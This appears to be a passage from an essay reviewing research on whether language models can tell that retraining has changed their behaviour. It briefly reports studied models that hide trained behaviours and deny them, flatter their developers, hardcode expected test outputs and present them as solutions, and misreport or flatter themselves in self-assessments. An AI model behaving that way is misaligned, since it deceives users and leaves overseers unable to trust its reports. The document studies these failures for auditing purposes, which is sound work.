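An injection disturbs a model's activations but does not change its weights, so the model can still compare those activations with whatever standard of normal activity the weights contain. Retraining changes the weights, and a single round can change how the model behaves, the standard by which it would judge that behaviour, and how it answers questions about itself. The model also keeps no copy of its earlier weights to compare with the new ones.

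Suppose a model usually prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $120, and developers train it further until it usually takes the coin toss. Each training step changes some of the weights slightly, and the final weights don't record which ones changed or what they were before. In principle, a model that had preferred the coin toss from the start could have exactly the same weights. If someone asked both models whether they used to be cautious, they would give the same answer, so they couldn't both be right.

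Retraining may leave traces, such as an old self-description that no longer fits the model's behavior, and the model might infer from them that it has changed. It needs such evidence to say "I have come to take risks", but it can say "I take risks" without any information about its past.

### Reporting a trained trait

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a narrower set of examples. Some of the examples showed risky choices but never stated that the model liked risk. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) says the models could afterwards report this tendency without any hints in the prompt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) recounts that other models, which had learned to write code with security flaws, gave answers such as "The code I write is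 insecure".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these tests with a very small change to a single layer. Gemma 2 9B described itself correctly in all its answers after learning to take risks, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B did so in 85% of its answers after learning to write insecure code. The models described themselves about as well when the researchers replaced the fine-tuning with one fixed pattern added to the activations, so in these cases retraining seems to work much like a permanent injection. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping them produced the right self-description in only 10% to 22% of answers. The self-descriptions seem to depend on the particular trait, and these results give no evidence of a shared signal of having been altered.

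In one question, researchers told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. Because the question already mentioned the change, the model only had to report its present preference to answer "risky." To test whether the model could detect a change, researchers would have to ask without saying whether it had been fine-tuned, and put the same question to unaltered models.

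A model might guess a trait as broad as liking risk, so Plunkett and colleagues tested something more detailed. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between things of one kind. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. A random number from −100 to 100 set how much each feature mattered to him. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the numbers. They used thousands of new choices to work out how much each feature actually affected the models' choices, and asked the models the same thing in separate conversations.

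The models' reports correlated with their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. The models couldn't have relied much on common sense, because the numbers were random, and they couldn't read their own choices, which were in other conversations. Training the models to report such numbers raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for characters left out of that training.

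These reports also describe the present, namely how the model now chooses when it imagines being Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models observe how they decide. Training on the choices may instead have taught them a matching self-description. The same two explanations could account for K.C.'s accurate ratings of his new personality.

### When the behaviour moves again

A self-description that is accurate after one round of training may be wrong after the next. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They first trained GPT-4o on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter of the word it would write next. Its accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, trained in the same way, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time after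 training on the same facts about Llama. Llama was also worse than GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o, so the result doesn't just reflect which model is more capable.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were about the model itself. On prompts to which GPT-4o now responded differently, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had at least partly changed with the behaviour.

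Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a feature of its answer by working out what it would say and then checking that answer. If it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, it can answer that the second letter is "u". This would explain why its predictions change when its behaviour does, since it has no stored description to go out of date. It would also explain why the models failed with longer answers, such as when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write. But the method can't reveal a change, because the model can only use its present weights to work out what it would say now.

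Self-ratings can also follow behaviour in both directions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them broadly harmful, and as less harmful again after the researchers trained them back. Someone with all three ratings can see that the model changed twice, but each version of the model gives only its own. If the final version rates itself harmless, it may well be right, but that rating doesn't show that the model was once harmful.

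In other cases the self-description lags behind the change. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of how readily each said yes to different kinds of question. The models learned to predict this, but the training also changed how readily they said yes. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. The paper singles out Llama-3.3-70B, which changed most, as partly describing the model it used to be. But Llama's predictions ranked the kinds of question more like its new behaviour (0.93) than its old (0.74), so Qwen seems the clearer example. K.R.'s self-description also lagged, but her change didn't come from learning to describe herself, as the models' did.

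Developers can also train a self-description directly. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AuditBench, a set of 56 models whose makers gave them hidden behaviours and then trained them not to admit them. One model praised whatever Anthropic's researchers showed it. Another, given an impossible programming problem, wrote the expected test results into its program and presented it as a solution. Neither ever admitted its behaviour when asked directly. Such a denial is not left over from an earlier state, though it may look like a lag if it happens to be true of the model before it acquired the behaviour. The trainers installed the denial, and could have installed a different answer just as easily.

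A denial can also match neither the old behaviour nor the new. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. It answered 0% for every exam subject, but in tests it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others. Probably no earlier version of the model always kept its correct answers. The researchers attribute similar denials about harmful behaviour to safety training, which teaches models to avoid such behaviour and may also teach them to deny it.

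### Answers that vary without retraining

A difference between one answer given before retraining and one given after is weak evidence of alteration, because a model may contradict itself even when nobody has changed it. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, de Lima Prestes (2025) asked five small models 21 questions about identity, consciousness, memory and similar topics, ten times each. No model gave a consistent account of itself. Answers describing the model as a mere program often conflicted with others that made it sound like a person.

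The models' weights did not change between repetitions, though the study calls the variation in their answers a failure to stay consistent over time. Each question started a new conversation, and the answers differed because the models chose words partly at random. A researcher who had retrained a model halfway through and compared one answer from each half could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the training. The largest model had only about seven billion weights, and larger ones may do better. The answers were also short, and a program judged which of them contradicted each other.

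A model can describe itself consistently and still be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar tested how well nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict their own behaviour in situations such as a user pushing back or a chance to cheat. The models gave much the same estimates when asked again. But the average correlation between their estimates and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their estimates for "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

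When asked about themselves, these models seem to have given a somewhat flattering description of AI assistants in general. They estimated a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than when asked about AI agents in general. Such a general description can't serve as a baseline for a particular model, and there is little reason to expect it to change when that model does.

This seems to conflict with the results of Betley and of Plunkett, whose models did report what they had learned. But Betley and Plunkett asked about traits they had just trained, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained and that vary across situations. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on Llama-3.3-70B. The model's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only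 from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can apparently learn to predict single answers without learning its general tendencies.

### Asking a model whether it has changed

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested the stronger claim, "I have come to take risks", in the case of safety. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, that other people had made for their own purposes. They gave each version and both original models 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it went along with a harmful request. They then compared each version's average score with its original's to determine whether it had become safer or riskier.

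The researchers then asked the fine-tuned versions how their own safety had shifted in each category. They also trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that helps a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They trained the adapter on versions whose shifts they had measured and tested it on other versions. The table shows the percentage of the time each method correctly chose between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". Only some of the categories had appeared in the adapter's training.

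| Method | Qwen, familiar | Gemma, familiar | Qwen, new | Gemma, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always giving the commonest answer in training | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| A classifier reading its internal states | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Asking it with the adapter attached | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

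Without help, the models did worse than random guessing, which provides no evidence that they could compare themselves with their earlier versions. The low score also doesn't mean that they had the right answer and reversed it, since a model would score this badly if it nearly always gave the same answer and that answer was rarely correct.

The adapter could do better because people had fine-tuned these models with methods that leave the original weights in place and add a separate correction to a layer's output. Suppose the original weights produce 5 and the correction is −2. The next layer receives only the sum, 3, which could also have come from 4 and −1. The coffee tasters had the same problem. Yoshida's adapter receives the 5 and the −2 separately. When the researchers gave it only the sum, its score on the hardest version of the test fell from 32.5 to 17.5. The adapter therefore depends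 on something like an unaltered copy of the model inside the altered one, and that copy is lost if developers overwrite the original weights.

Even with this help, the results for new categories are modest. Always giving the most common answer would have scored almost as well for Gemma and only about eight points lower for Qwen. Yoshida and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple classifier is competitive with their adapter at choosing between the labels. The adapter's main advantage is that it lets the model describe the change in words.

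Shenoy and colleagues trained a similar adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. The adapter had learned to produce statements about present behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors".

One of their experiments helps show whether such an adapter detects traits or changes. They took two models that already had a hidden behaviour and trained a new adapter on further versions of each, so the behaviour was already present when the adapter's training began. The models still reported it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour came after the adapter's training. The adapter therefore seems to detect traits even when they are not new, but to detect them better when they are.

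It's debatable whose report this is. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) points out that one can describe the result either as an interpreter reporting a change that someone has made to it, or as a changed model that has learned to report the change. The weights are the same either way, and the researchers supplied the comparison with the original model through the training examples.

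### A baseline from outside

An ordinary model can't consult its earlier weights, but someone could give it a baseline in the prompt. Transcripts of its earlier conversations are the most obvious choice, because retraining can't alter them. The model would need a reason to believe the transcripts came from its own earlier version and not from another model with the same name. It would also need a record of how it answers now, since its description of itself may be out of date or generic. A drop from eight cautious choices in ten old conversations to six in ten new ones could easily be chance, but a drop from 800 to 600 in 1,000 almost certainly would not be.

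Transcripts cover only the situations that came up, and a model has no obvious advantage in interpreting its own. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour and had them predict how they would behave in other situations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the models' actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records, although most of them were about other models.

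*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes having the same judge rate a model's behaviour before and after a change. The judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model, because its biases cancel. If it always scores ten points too low, for example, the difference between its two scores is still right. But a judge that can't tell secure code from insecure code would miss a change from one to the other. Harmful fine-tuning showed up in the models' direct answers, but letting them reason first largely hid it. A comparison that used only reasoned answers could therefore miss a change that users would see in direct ones.

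A published account of the model's intended character would provide a different kind of baseline. Comparing the model with it could show that the model doesn't behave as its developers wanted, but not whether this is new, since the model may never have behaved as intended. If the developers changed the model and the account together, the two would still agree, and only someone with the old edition could detect the change. The model may also have learned to recite the account in training, so the comparison would need to be based on what the model does.

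The best baseline is probably an unaltered copy, because researchers can ask it questions that nobody thought to ask before the retraining. They can also compare the two models' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this, and also has an investigating model ask both models the same questions. In one example, the fine-tuned model gave precise dosages and safety warnings when asked about medicines, while the original answered in general terms.

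Differences from the copy can still be hard to interpret. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, any fine-tuning changes internal readings, so researchers also need a copy that has had a similar amount of harmless training. Comparing answers to ordinary questions will also miss a change that appears only in response to an unusual prompt. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests written in code but otherwise behaved normally. Their adapter helped expose seven of the nine at least once, although the models never mentioned the code.

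Suppose researchers give a retrained model 1,000 answers from its unaltered copy, 1,000 of its own, and a record of the training. It could reasonably conclude that the training made it take more risks than the copy. Whether it could also say "I have come to take risks" depends on whether it counts as the same model as before, which is the question that Clara's copy raised. Either way, the model would not have this conclusion in its next conversation unless someone saved it and supplied it again.
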